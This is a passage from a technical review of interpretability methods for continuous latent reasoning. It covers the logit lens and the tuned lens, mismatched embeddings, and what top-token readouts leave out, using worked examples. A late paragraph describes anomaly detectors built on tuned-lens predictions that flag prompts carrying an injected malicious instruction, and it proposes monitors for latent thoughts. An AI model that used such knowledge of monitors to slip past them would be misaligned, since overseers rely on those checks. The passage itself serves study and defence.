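Rizvi-Martel and colleagues defend the logit lens for Coconut by arguing that with shared weights it "effectively measures cosine similarity between latent thoughts and vocabulary tokens". If so, a readout would show which ordinary inputs a thought resembles, which would be much closer to what the next step receives than a hypothetical output word.

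The difficulty is that the lens computes dot products, which also depend on length:

row · h = (length of row) × (length of h) × cosine

For a given thought, the length of h is the same for every token and can't affect their order. The lengths of the rows can. Suppose a tied table contains the rows A = (4, 0) and B = (1, 1), and the thought is h = (1, 1):

| Token | Dot product with h | Cosine with h |
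|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.71 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 |

The logit lens ranks A first, with a probability of 88%. Cosine similarity ranks B first, with a perfect match, because h is identical to the vector the model would receive after writing B. An analyst who treated the logit lens as a measure of similarity would describe an exact copy of B's embedding as A.

The two rankings are sure to agree only if all rows have the same length, because a longer row in the same direction gives a token a higher positive score. Row lengths differed in the tied OLMo model that Lopardo and colleagues examined. Early in its training, row length rose with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in their sample of text, and fell for the most common tokens. The untied model's input rows were much more uniform, with most lengths between 0.8 and 1.0. Using a tied table to compare inputs therefore brings in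 length differences typical of an output table.

Dividing each score by the length of its row would fix the ranking, but the corrected scores would no longer be the ones that determine which word the model outputs, because those depend on row length.

Even if the input and output rows were equal, h would not play the same role at both ends of the network. In the two-token example, a state predicts B only if it scores higher on B's row than on A's, and B's own embedding, (1, 1), does not. The state (−1, 3) scores −4 on A and 2 on B, which gives B a probability of 99.8%, yet its cosine with B's row is only 0.45. The state that predicts B is therefore quite different from the vector that represents B as an input, although both depend on the same row of the shared table. In ordinary generation, the model chooses token B and then takes B's embedding as its next input. Coconut skips the token choice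 and uses (−1, 3) as the next input instead of (1, 1).

A tied model has only one table, so an analyst can't pick the wrong one. A high cosine with a token's row is still a good reason to expect the first layer to handle the thought somewhat as it handles that token. In an untied model, a high logit is not a good reason to expect this, so it makes sense to report the cosine beside the logit. An analyst can judge whether a cosine is high by comparing it with the cosines between final-layer states on ordinary text and the next token's row.

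Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use W_U h to track which answer a Coconut model favours on graph problems. For this, it only has to give the word the model would output, so they mostly don't need the lens to measure similarity.

### Moving thoughts closer to the embeddings

In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) treat the mismatch as a problem to fix in training. They measure how far a vector lies from the *convex hull* of the input embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In the untied example, the hull is the triangle with the three rows of W_E as its corners. The thought h = (3, 1) lies outside this triangle, about 2.24 from its nearest point.

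Their method builds the next input from two parts. One is the hidden state h. The other is a weighted average of the input embeddings, where the weight of each token w is the probability p(w) that the model gives it as the next token, after the least likely tokens have been dropped:

e_pred = sum over tokens w of p(w) × (input row of w)

e_fusion = α h + (1 − α) e_pred

The coefficient α sets the share of the hidden state. Since e_pred is a weighted average of embeddings, it always lies inside the hull, and only the share that comes from h can stick out. This gives a simple bound:

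distance of e_fusion from hull ≤ α × distance of h from hull

Liu and colleagues set α to 0.6, which guarantees that fusion reduces the distance from the hull by at least 40%. In the example, with all three tokens kept, e_pred is about (0.01, 0.99), nearly the same as the input row for A. The fused vector is (1.80, 1.00), which lies 1.27 from the hull. Its cosine similarity is still higher with B (0.88) than with A (0.48). Fusion has made the vector more like an ordinary input, but the W_E reading still disagrees with the logit lens.

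A short distance to the hull is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the hull contains averages of thousands of unrelated tokens, which the model would never have received as inputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the distance as a lower bound on the real mismatch.

They trained three sizes of Llama model on GSM8K and tested them on four sets of arithmetic word problems. The table gives average accuracy, and the last column shows how many percentage points their method lost when they fed back raw hidden states without fusion:

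| Model | Embeddings | Written reasoning | Coconut | Latent Thoughts Tuning | Loss without fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | tied | 29.9 | 25.2 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | tied | 50.5 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | untied | 61.7 | 41.5 | 68.8 | 23.5 |

Coconut nearly matched written reasoning at 3B but fell 20 points behind at 8B. Without fusion, the 8B version of Latent Thoughts Tuning scored 45.3%, while a variant that replaced the thoughts with pause tokens, which carry no hidden state, scored 61.6%. Raw hidden states seem to have hurt performance in the 8B model.

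Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to untied embeddings, but the 8B model is both the only untied model and the largest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of untying from that of size. It also had a lower learning rate, fewer passes through the data and up to four thoughts at a time instead of two. According to their theory, α should be smaller when the mismatch is larger, but they used 0.6 for all three models and so did not test this. A tied and an untied model of the same size would make a much better comparison.

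Even if untying is the cause, accuracy is only indirect evidence about readouts, because the experiment shows that a model performs poorly with certain vectors as inputs. A thought could have a sensible logit-lens reading and still be a poor input to the first layer, since the reading depends on W_U and the first layer does not. A model could also learn to use a thought that matches no row in either vocabulary matrix.

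Liu and colleagues also took six thoughts for each of 20 questions and plotted them in three dimensions. In the 8B Coconut model, the thoughts from different questions had almost merged into a single point after two steps. If they are as similar as the plot suggests, a lens will return much the same words for every question, whichever matrix the analyst chooses. However, smaller differences between the thoughts may remain in dimensions the plot leaves out.

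### A case where the input is known

Coconut provides no independent record of what a thought contains, so it is hard to tell whether a reading is right. Soft Thinking, a method that Zhen Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does provide one. It requires no training. At each step the model computes its next-token probabilities and feeds in the average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, instead of the embedding of a single chosen token. This is the same kind of average as e_pred. Deng and colleagues train models to reason with similar mixtures.

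In these methods, a vocabulary readout of h describes the next input because the method builds that input from the readout. Coconut never does this. The input is a weighted sum of the rows of W_E, with weights computed from h using W_U, so the weights and rows determine it exactly.

Reading the mixture itself with the wrong matrix can reverse the order of its tokens. In the untied example, a mixture of 30% A and 70% B is the vector (0.7, 0.3). Applying W_U and softmax gives 70% for A and 23% for B, so A ranks first despite its smaller weight. Applying W_E and softmax gives 53% for B, 36% for A and 11% for C. The order of A and B is now right, but the percentages don't match the mixture weights, and C isn't in the mixture at all. Softmax converts scores into output probabilities, and there is no reason to expect these to match the weights of an average.

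Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Soft Thinking to test whether a model continues to represent several candidates when its input contains several. Their main model was QwQ-32B, a 64-layer reasoning model from Alibaba. At each step they mixed the embeddings of the 15 most likely tokens, and every 50 steps they applied the logit lens at five layers. They consider the lens well motivated here because the inputs are combinations of embeddings. But QwQ-32B has separate input and output matrices, so the embeddings come from W_E while the lens uses W_U. The readings are best understood as predictions of the next token at different depths, not as lists of the tokens in the mixture.

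On 500 competition maths problems, the entropy of these predictions followed almost the same course with Soft Thinking as with ordinary written reasoning. It was high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the last. Because the two runs might have contained different text, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also processed a single step of a Soft Thinking run twice, once with the mixture and once with only its most likely token, leaving everything before it unchanged. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions, which is zero when two distributions are identical, never rose much above 0.1 and fell to around 0.0001 in the middle layers. The hidden states from the two passes had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

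Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model collapses the mixture to a single interpretation within the first few layers, but they also note that the inputs were already nearly discrete. The entropy of the mixture weights averaged 0.18 nats, about that of a mixture with 95.6% of one token and 4.4% of another. Replacing such a mixture with its main token barely changes the input, so the two should produce similar states whether or not the model can keep two candidates apart.

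To get around the problem, they gave a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. The entropy of the readout dropped sharply in the last layers no matter how many tokens they mixed, but it stayed high in a copy of the model with random weights. This is good evidence that pretraining teaches a model to settle on a next token even when its input is thoroughly mixed.

A lens distribution concentrated on one token is better evidence that the model is confident about the next token than that it has discarded the mixture, because different inputs can lead to the same next token. After an even mixture of "Monday" and "Tuesday", for example, a model might predict a comma with near certainty while its hidden state still contains information about both days. A more direct test would use even mixtures of two tokens that matter to the problem, such as "9" and "180", and check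 whether the later steps of the calculation depend on both.

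## Using a tuned lens on states it was not fitted to

The logit lens uses only the model's existing weights, and its readings are often poor at inner layers. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct this by fitting a small map for each layer. Fitting requires training data and a target, and both are a problem for continuous thoughts. If the lens is fitted on text, its training data doesn't include the states at latent positions. Fitting it at latent positions instead means training it to match a next-word prediction that the model doesn't use there.

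### What a translator learns

Each layer adds an update to the running state. The state that reaches the final normalisation is therefore

h_ℓ + (the sum of the updates from all later layers)

The logit lens replaces that sum with zero. This would do little harm if the updates averaged out to nothing, but they may not. If the later layers add much the same vector to every state, the model can come to rely on it, and a lens that leaves it out passes W_U a state unlike any it was trained to score. Belrose and colleagues put a learned constant, b_ℓ, in place of the zero. They also found that the directions in which states vary most shift from layer to layer, so they added a learned matrix, A_ℓ, that converts the state to the coordinates of the final layer. The full lens is

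TunedLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

To fit a translator, they run the frozen model on ordinary text and record two distributions at every position. One is p, the model's final prediction of the next token, and the other is q, the softmax of the lens's scores. They adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens v of p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

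The loss does not use the actual next token in the text. This is deliberate, because a probe trained on correct answers can learn to compute them itself, even if the model hasn't. Each translator starts as the identity matrix with b_ℓ = 0, which is the logit lens, and is then trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total.

### Results on ordinary text

Belrose and colleagues measured how strongly the logit lens is biased toward some tokens regardless of context. They averaged the lens's token probabilities over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final layer, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically understates the probability of tokens to which the model gives high probability by a factor of about 16. By comparison, the final predictions of two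 Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token at more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. The tuned lens greatly reduced the bias and predicted the final output better in every model family they tested.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also tested translators on layers they had not been fitted to. The resulting increase in prediction error is called the *transfer penalty*. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was small between neighbouring layers and larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates vary together. The rank correlation between the penalty and this similarity was −0.78. A few coordinates have enormous variance in the model's later layers. Translators fitted on layers with these coordinates did worse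 on layers without them than translators fitted on those layers did in the other direction.

Transfer to a fine-tuned model went much better. Belrose and colleagues fitted a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied its translators to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, keeping Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On chat conversations, they found no significant difference between the transferred lens and one fitted on Vicuna. On general text, the divergence from the model's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

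This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a text lens on Coconut or CODI, which are also fine-tuned language models. But fine-tuning changed only Vicuna's weights, and it still receives a token embedding at every position. Latent reasoning also changes the kind of input, which creates the mismatch that Liu and colleagues set out to reduce. The covariance result is probably the better guide, although it compares layers rather than kinds of position.

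The tuned lens also passed a causal test on text. Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the lens's output, then erased each one from the running model. Directions with larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's next-token predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This result supports the lens where next-token predictions are the model's output.

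Later work has mostly extended the method to smaller parts of the network and reduced the resources it needs. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes lenses for the separate outputs of attention, feed-forward networks and single attention heads. A translator for a full-width state needs d² + d parameters, which is about 4.2 million for Llama 3.2 1B, where d is 2,048. One translator per layer adds up to about 5% of that model's size. Ordinary translators at the many more points that paper reads would together have nearly half as many parameters as the model itself. Some variants use fewer parameters by approximating the learned part with low-rank matrices. Others compute the loss on only the most probable tokens, which saves memory but biases the fit. All of these lenses are still trained to match the model's next-token distribution.

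### Nothing to fit at the top, and an unused target below

At the final layer, the target p is softmax(W_U Norm(h_L)), where h_L is the output of the last layer. The logit lens already computes this distribution, so the KL divergence is zero before any training. The standard tuned lens has no translator at this layer because there is nothing for one to learn. The tuned lens is therefore the same as the logit lens on h, the vector that Coconut feeds back and most papers read. An analyst who gets different results from the two lenses on h must have used a translator fitted to another layer or normalised the state twice.

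The tuned lens can add information only at the inner layers of a latent position. If its translators were fitted on ordinary text, the states there may be off-distribution for them. Fitting new translators at latent positions removes that problem, but their target is then softmax(W_U h), the logit-lens reading of the outgoing thought. With a perfect fit, every inner layer would show that same reading, even if it were flat or meaningless. Such a lens can help find how early in the stack the reading becomes predictable, but it can't correct the reading.

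A low loss therefore means less at latent positions, where it shows only that the tuned lens matches another lens, the projection of the final layer onto the vocabulary. On text, a low loss means that the tuned lens has recovered what the model is about to output.

### How a lens falls back on its own default tokens

A text-fitted translator can also produce a confident word that has almost nothing to do with the thought. Training teaches A to keep the directions that help predict the next token in text, and it may shrink others. If a thought lies mostly along directions that A shrinks, A h is small and the sum A h + b is close to b. The output is then close to

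softmax(W_U Norm(b))

which is the same for every such thought. The tokens at the top of this distribution are the lens's defaults.

A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the unembedding rows are (3, 0) for "9", (−3, 0) for "180" and (0, 3) for "Therefore". The translator keeps the first coordinate, divides the second by 10, and adds b = (0, 1). The normalisation is RMS with all gains equal to 1.

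| State | A h + b | "9" | "180" | "Therefore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), from text | (4, 1.1) | 95% | under 1% | 5% |
| (0.2, 5), a thought | (0.2, 1.5) | 3% | 1% | 97% |
| (0.2, −5), another thought | (0.2, 0.5) | 9% | under 1% | 91% |
| (0, 0), no input | (0, 1) | 1% | 1% | 97% |

The tuned lens works on text, but it gives "Therefore" a probability over 90% for both thoughts, as it does for an empty input. The two thoughts point in nearly opposite directions, so the next layer could treat them quite differently. The logit lens does separate them, giving "Therefore" 97% for the first and less than 1% for the second. Normalisation makes the tuned lens's problem worse because it scales a small sum back up to full size, so the readout looks as sharp as a real prediction.

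An empty input is an extreme case. More often, the states at one position differ only slightly from a large shared mean μ, so the lens prints roughly the same tokens for all of them, given by A μ + b. If a lens could give only one fixed distribution q, its loss, the average KL divergence, would be lowest when q was the average of the targets p. A lens fitted at a position where little varies will therefore tend to print what the final layer predicts there on average.

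The tuned lens acts much like a logit lens along directions that never occurred in its training data. Each training step changes A only along the states used in that step, so along other directions A stays near the identity, where it started. A reading of an unfamiliar state can therefore combine learned corrections, defaults and raw logit-lens scores, and a reader can't tell from the token list which one produced a given word.

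### Fitting lenses to CODI

In a series of 2026 blog posts, the pseudonymous researcher Realmbird fitted tuned lenses to the CODI model that Cywinski and colleagues had built on Llama 3.2 1B. Realmbird fitted the first lens to the model's states on text, using 500 GSM8K samples over three epochs, and fitted others to states from all or some of the latent positions. The posts number the vectors from 0. Most of their illustrations come from a single prompt whose supposed answer was 10.

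| Translators fitted to | What the readings showed |
|---|---|
| text | 10 at vectors 1, 3 and 5 |
| vectors 1 to 6 | much the same as the final layer; the end-of-reasoning marker from vector 6 onwards |
| vectors 2, 4 and 6 | many ordinary words and line breaks |
| vectors 1, 3 and 5 | only numbers, even at vector 0; 10 among them |
| vectors 3 and 5 | no 10 |
| vector 5 alone | "Therefore" in many places, including vectors 1 and 3 |
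| vector 3 alone | "Therefore" at odd vectors only |

Realmbird expected a lens fitted to the thoughts to beat one fitted to text, but the text lens found the final answer more often. In the first post, Realmbird took this as a sign that the thoughts stay close to the geometry of text. That may well be true, because CODI learns to write out solutions with the same weights, which Cywinski and colleagues suggest could push its silent reasoning towards similar representations. But the comparison is weak evidence for it, partly because the lenses were fitted to very different amounts of data. With their solutions, 500 GSM8K problems contain perhaps 100,000 tokens, each giving one training state per layer. If the lenses fitted to thoughts used the same problems, a lens fitted to six latent positions had 3,000 states per layer, and one fitted to a single position had 500. Those 500 vectors span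 at most 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, so they leave most of the translator undetermined.

Judging a lens by how often it shows the final answer also conflicts with the loss, which rewards matching the final layer. Cywinski and colleagues found that the final answer doesn't appear in the top-layer readings of this model's thoughts, probably because the written solutions used in training leave out the last step. A lens fitted at latent positions learns to reproduce those readings, so the better it fits, the less often it should show the final answer. The text lens therefore scores higher by departing further from the readings it is meant to match. The post also suggests that the lens for vectors 1 to 6 overfitted because it mirrored the final layer, but the loss rewards that mirroring. Overfitting would show up as a worse match on new problems.

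A high score for the end-of-reasoning marker at vector 6 has at least two possible explanations. The lens could be correctly reproducing a sensible prediction, since the program inserts the marker after six thoughts and the model has learned in written mode to produce it when a solution is complete. The marker could also be a default that scores high whatever the thought contains. In a later post, Realmbird found that the main direction of variation in the hidden states projects onto the same marker, which suggests that the states themselves contribute to the score. Running the lens on a zero vector and on the average thought would help distinguish the two explanations.

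"Therefore" looks more like a default. With most of the lenses, it entered the top tokens only after vector 3 and became more common up to vector 6. Realmbird proposed that the model commits to an answer at vector 3 and signals a conclusion at vector 5. But when a very small training set included vector 5, the word also appeared at vectors 1 and 3, which Realmbird acknowledged could be a side effect of overfitting. If the final layer often favours "Therefore" at vector 5, a lens fitted only there will learn the word as its average target and produce it at other positions too.

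The lens fitted to vector 3 showed "Therefore" at odd vectors but not at even ones, so a fixed offset can't be the whole explanation. The likely reason is that odd and even thoughts form separate groups. Realmbird found them clearly split along the two main directions of variation, and *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that CODI's thoughts converge to two modes and move between them. Each group has its own mean, so the same translator can have one default output for odd vectors and another for even ones. A word that appears at every other step could therefore reflect only which group a vector belongs to, rather than anything about the problem being solved.

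The lenses fitted separately to odd and even vectors gave the reverse of the expected result. In this model, the logit lens shows intermediate results most clearly at vectors 2 and 4, so the even lens should have learned to print numbers. It printed words and line breaks, while the odd lens printed numbers. A shift of one between the vectors used for fitting and those used for reading would produce this reversal, and the small sample might too. The posts cite the contrast as confirming the alternation between storage and calculation in *Scratchpad Thinking*, but it is poor support for that claim until someone rules out a shift.

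The second post tested the lens for vectors 1 to 6 on states from outside latent reasoning, and it failed to give sensible readings. This is the reverse of the Vicuna result, since the model's weights stayed the same and only the kind of position changed. The failure is also some evidence against the idea that thoughts and text share a geometry, although a translator fitted to so few states might fail on text anyway.

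### The lens that found the wrong answer

The prompt behind the claim that the text lens reveals the final answer describes a team of 3 that takes on 5 more people, after which everyone on it brings in another 2. The question is how many people the team then has. Cywinski and colleagues, who wrote it, give the steps:

3 + 5 = 8

8 × 2 = 16

8 + 16 = 24

The correct answer is 24, but the first post gives it as 10, the sum of the three numbers in the question. It reports that the plain logit lens shows 8 and 16, which are the correct intermediate results, but never 10. The post counts this in favour of the tuned lens, which does show 10, although 10 doesn't belong in the solution.

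The 10 might still mean something. If the model answered 10, the lens may have picked up the mistake in advance. If it answered 24, the 10 could be a discarded shortcut, or a common small number that a lens fitted on grade-school arithmetic tends to produce. Comparing the reading with the model's output over many prompts, including ones where it gets the sum wrong, would help tell these explanations apart.

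The follow-up posts do not correct the 10, but the third one narrows the claim. On a new problem with the answer 360, the text lens showed 720 and 350 at vectors 0 and 1. Realmbird noted that these are twice the answer and ten less than it, and found that neither was among the most common answers in the lens's training data, which makes simple memorisation less likely. But many numbers are related to 360 by doubling or a small subtraction, so such a match is easy to find afterwards. The third post concludes that the earlier pattern at vectors 3 and 5 may have been specific to one prompt, and that the tuned lens might only show potential outputs.

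The mistake over one prompt doesn't invalidate the detection rates, which the posts calculated over a larger set of problems. Those rates were highest at vectors 2 and 4 for every lens, whether Realmbird counted only the top token or the top ten. They are hard to interpret, though, because the first post calls the detected numbers final answers in one place and intermediate answers in another. If the numbers are intermediate answers, the peaks agree with what Cywinski and colleagues found with the logit lens, but if they are final answers, the peaks would be a new finding that conflicts with theirs.

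### Two decoders for one recurrent model

Huginn-3.5B, by comparison, has its own trained decoder. Before choosing a word, the model passes the state at one position repeatedly through the same four blocks, R1 to R4. It doesn't produce continuous thoughts in the sense used here, because the state returns to a lower point in the stack rather than to the next position in the sequence. After the last round, two further blocks, called the *coda*, convert the output of R4 into a form that W_U can map to token scores.

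In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) read the state after every block with the logit lens and with what they call the *coda lens*, which runs the state through the coda before projecting it onto the vocabulary. The model answered short arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, using 16 rounds of recurrence and no written reasoning. For 100 questions, they counted how many of the top five tokens could begin a number.

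The lenses gave opposite results. Many of the logit lens's top tokens were numeric after R1, R2 and R3, but almost none were after R4. With the coda lens, nearly all were numeric after R4 and virtually none after R1 or R2. In one case the logit lens decoded R4 as "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same state as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. At R1 in the same round, the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification", and the logit lens ranked 5, 3 and 1 highest.

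The architecture explains much of this. Only R4's output ever enters the coda, so reading R4 with the coda lens after eight rounds gives the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped there. The model never passes R1's output through the coda, so the general words about answering may reflect the coda more than the state. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 looks so different because its output has to serve both the next round and the coda. They conclude that analysts must choose a lens for each layer, and for the rest of their study they read R3 with the logit lens and R4 with the coda lens.

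Someone using only the logit lens might conclude that the model loses track of the numbers once per round. The coda lens corrects that impression, but the numbers it decodes are not necessarily correct, since Huginn solved only 19% of these sums. In a small independent project that adapted the logit lens to Huginn's architecture, von Busch (2026) found that decoded answers changed from incorrect to correct over successive rounds, which is consistent with early predictions improving with more computation.

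A continuous thought is fed back into the model instead of being passed to the unembedding matrix W_U, so it has no coda to decode it. A fitted decoder for the thoughts has to be obtained some other way, and there is no trained output at those positions to check it against.

### A tuned lens for image tokens

Vision-language models are closer to Coconut in that they also receive inputs that are not rows of the embedding table. An image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector, and a trained connector converts it into an input for the language model. However, these vectors come from outside the language model, and researchers can look at the image to see what they should represent, which they cannot do for a continuous thought.

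Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, trained such connectors for several language models whose own weights stayed frozen. They then fitted tuned lenses only at image positions, using 2,000 images and about 1.15 million image tokens. A GPT-5 judge decided whether any of the top five words matched the patch or the rest of the image. The judge agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases. The table gives the percentage of image tokens it found interpretable, averaged over layers:

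| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens scored 1.8 points higher than the logit lens in one model and lower in the other three. In OLMo it did better than the logit lens in the early layers but 31 to 44 points worse in the late ones. Its translators were trained on states from the right kind of position, and probably on hundreds of times as many as the translators for CODI's thoughts, so neither too little data nor mismatched positions is likely to explain the lower scores.

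The tuned lens's training target, the model's final next-word prediction, is a more likely explanation. Krojer and colleagues trained their connectors with a loss that counts only the words of the caption, so the training doesn't reward correct next-word predictions at image positions. Coconut's loss similarly skips the latent positions. Even a sensible next-word prediction at an image position might not describe the patch. For a picture containing the written word "couch", the logit lens gave "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of the word but don't name what the patch shows. A tuned lens learns to produce such continuations at earlier layers.

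LatentLens reads states without a prediction target. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million image captions through each language model and stored the states of the words at eight layers. To read an image token, they find the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to it and return the corresponding words and their captions. An image token can match a stored state from a different layer, and tokens at the input often matched word states from the middle of the network. A comparison with the embedding table would miss those matches.

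In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues reported that the method also has defaults. In some models, a few stored states had become the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the image. They removed these "hub neighbours" by rescaling every coordinate by its mean and spread, separately for the image tokens and the stored states. This kept interpretability at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers in the three worst-affected models.

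Readability also depended on the connector's training task. When Krojer and colleagues trained it to help answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, instead of to help write captions, interpretability fell by 30 to 34 points, and the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background". A continuous thought trained only to help with a later answer might be similarly hard to read by this method. Krojer and colleagues name latent reasoning as a possible extension, where the library would presumably hold states from written solutions instead of captions. They haven't tested whether the words LatentLens returns predict what the model does with an image token.

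### When to fit a lens and what to hold out

Fitting a lens is useful for questions about inner layers, such as how early in the stack a number becomes the leading candidate, especially in model families where the logit lens fails even on text. It adds nothing to a reading of h. For the inner layers of a latent position, fitting one lens on text and another on thoughts from the same trained model is worthwhile, because a word that appears under only one lens probably depends on how that lens was fitted.

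A tuned lens fitted to text is worth applying to continuous thoughts only if it first beats the logit lens on held-out text. If it does, the next step is to compare the covariance of text states with that of thoughts at each layer, and to treat readings cautiously at layers where the two differ sharply.

A lens fitted to thoughts should be tested on whole problems held out from training. If vectors from one problem appear in both the training and test sets, the lens can score well by fitting features specific to that problem. Evaluations should report the lens's KL divergence at each latent position alongside that of a constant guess, the average final-layer distribution at that position across the training problems. A lens that can't beat this guess has learned which words are common at that position but little about individual thoughts. Fitting a translator on odd positions and testing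 it on even ones, and the reverse, shows whether it works on positions it was not fitted to.

An analyst can easily list the default tokens, which the lens prints without information about a particular problem, by running each translator on a zero vector, on the mean text state and on the mean thought at each position. If "Therefore" or the end-of-reasoning marker is on that list, its appearance in a readout needs no further explanation. For a number, the analyst can compare its score under the individual thought with its score under the mean thought.

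A lens can help detect anomalies even when the words it produces are wrong. Belrose and colleagues trained anomaly detectors on how tuned-lens predictions change from layer to layer on normal prompts, then tested them on prompts with a malicious instruction added. The detectors, which did not have to interpret any tokens, were perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, though a simpler method based on distances between hidden states did about as well overall. A similar monitor for continuous thoughts could flag runs with unusual readings, provided that it is tested on problems and failures not used to fit either the lens or the detector.

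## Reading the token list: what the top tokens leave out

Published readouts of continuous thoughts rarely show more than ten tokens per thought. Even when those tokens hold nearly all the probability, they can leave out most of what the vector contains.

### Where the information is lost

Projecting a thought onto the vocabulary loses very little by itself. If W_U has full rank, only one vector h can produce a given list of logits. An analyst with the full list could recover that vector with the pseudoinverse of W_U:

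h = W_U⁺ × (list of logits)

Softmax removes at most one direction. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two thoughts give identical probabilities only if their difference v satisfies

W_U v = (c, c, …, c)

for some constant c. When W_U has full rank, all such vectors lie along a single line, and there may be none apart from zero.

Nearly all of the information loss comes from listing only the top tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, each exact logit gives one linear equation in 768 unknowns, so ten logits leave at least 758 dimensions undetermined. Many papers print the tokens without their scores, which narrows h down even less, because the reader learns only the order of the ten tokens and that all the others scored lower.

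A model with three dimensions and four tokens shows how much this can hide. Suppose it produces two continuous thoughts, h₁ = (2, 0, 5) and h₂ = (2, 0, −5):

| Token | Row in W_U | Score for h₁ | Probability | Score for h₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0.01) | 6.05 | 98.1% | 5.95 | 97.8% |
| D | (1, −1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.7% | 2.00 | 1.9% |
| B | (0, 3, −0.01) | −0.05 | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
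| C | (−2, −2, 0.01) | −3.95 | under 0.1% | −4.05 | under 0.1% |

The two thoughts have a cosine similarity of −0.72, but both readouts rank the tokens A, D, B, C and give A about 98%, so an analyst would conclude that the thoughts are the same. If the next layer multiplies its input by the weights (0, 0, 1), it gets 5 from one thought and −5 from the other.

The full scores do contain the difference. In this model, the third coordinate equals

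(200/3) × (score of A + score of B) + 100 × (score of C)

which gives 400 − 395 = 5 for h₁ and 400 − 405 = −5 for h₂. But the calculation magnifies small differences a hundredfold. Rounding the scores to whole numbers makes the two lists identical and gives a third coordinate of 0 for both. C, whose score separates them here, is also the token that a top-3 readout would drop.

### Directions that barely affect the scores

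In the example, the information lies in a direction along which every row of W_U has a component close to zero. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) looked for such directions in Meta's LLaMA 2 models. A singular value decomposition of W_U ranks the directions of the hidden state by how strongly they affect the token scores. Cancedda called the weakest 5% *dark*, by analogy with dark matter. In the 13B model, that is 256 of 5,120 dimensions.

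These directions matter for prediction. When Cancedda filtered the output of the feed-forward network at layer 3 (counting from zero), the model predicted text poorly until the filter let the last 5% through. This was because of attention sinks. Each attention head's weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when there is nothing useful to fetch, and the model learns to use the first token for this. The network at layer 3 marks that token with a long vector that is almost entirely dark, so it interferes little with the prediction of the next word.

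Cancedda had expected the model to store long-range information about the text in dark directions, but the results gave little support for this. When Cancedda swapped the filtered parts of states between unrelated texts, which leaves the shared first token intact, the dark 5% no longer made a sharp difference. Another filter, applied after layer 12, removed a quarter of all directions but kept the dark ones, and the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. On ordinary text, much of what the top tokens leave out seems to be either housekeeping or fairly dispensable.

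This finding may not carry over to continuous thoughts. Cancedda found the dark vector in the inner layers, and the last few layers erase it before the model outputs a word. A continuous thought is taken after those layers, but it also serves as the next input, so training could favour keeping such signals in it. Coconut's loss ignores the scores at latent positions, so there is also no particular pressure to keep the signals in dark directions. They could equally lie in directions to which W_U responds strongly, and would then look like a stray word in the token list.

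An attention sink also shows that a vector can affect the rest of the run without containing a fact or a number. Other LLaMA 2 tokens that drew attention from many later positions also had an unusually large dark component. In a continuous thought, such a component might change how much the answer attends to that position, with hardly any effect on the thought's top tokens.

Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions within a thought that most affect the training loss, and found that a thought's influence on the output is often concentrated in a few of them. The 758 undetermined dimensions should therefore not be counted as 758 dimensions of hidden reasoning. A short token list could in principle capture the few influential directions. To check, an analyst would have to measure how much those directions overlap with the unembedding rows of the listed tokens, because the overlap can't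 be determined from the tokens and their probabilities alone.

### Words beyond the next one

A hidden state can also contain information about words after the next one. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New" and then "York". Pal and colleagues copied the hidden state at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt, added "New" as the next token, and checked whether the model continued with "York".

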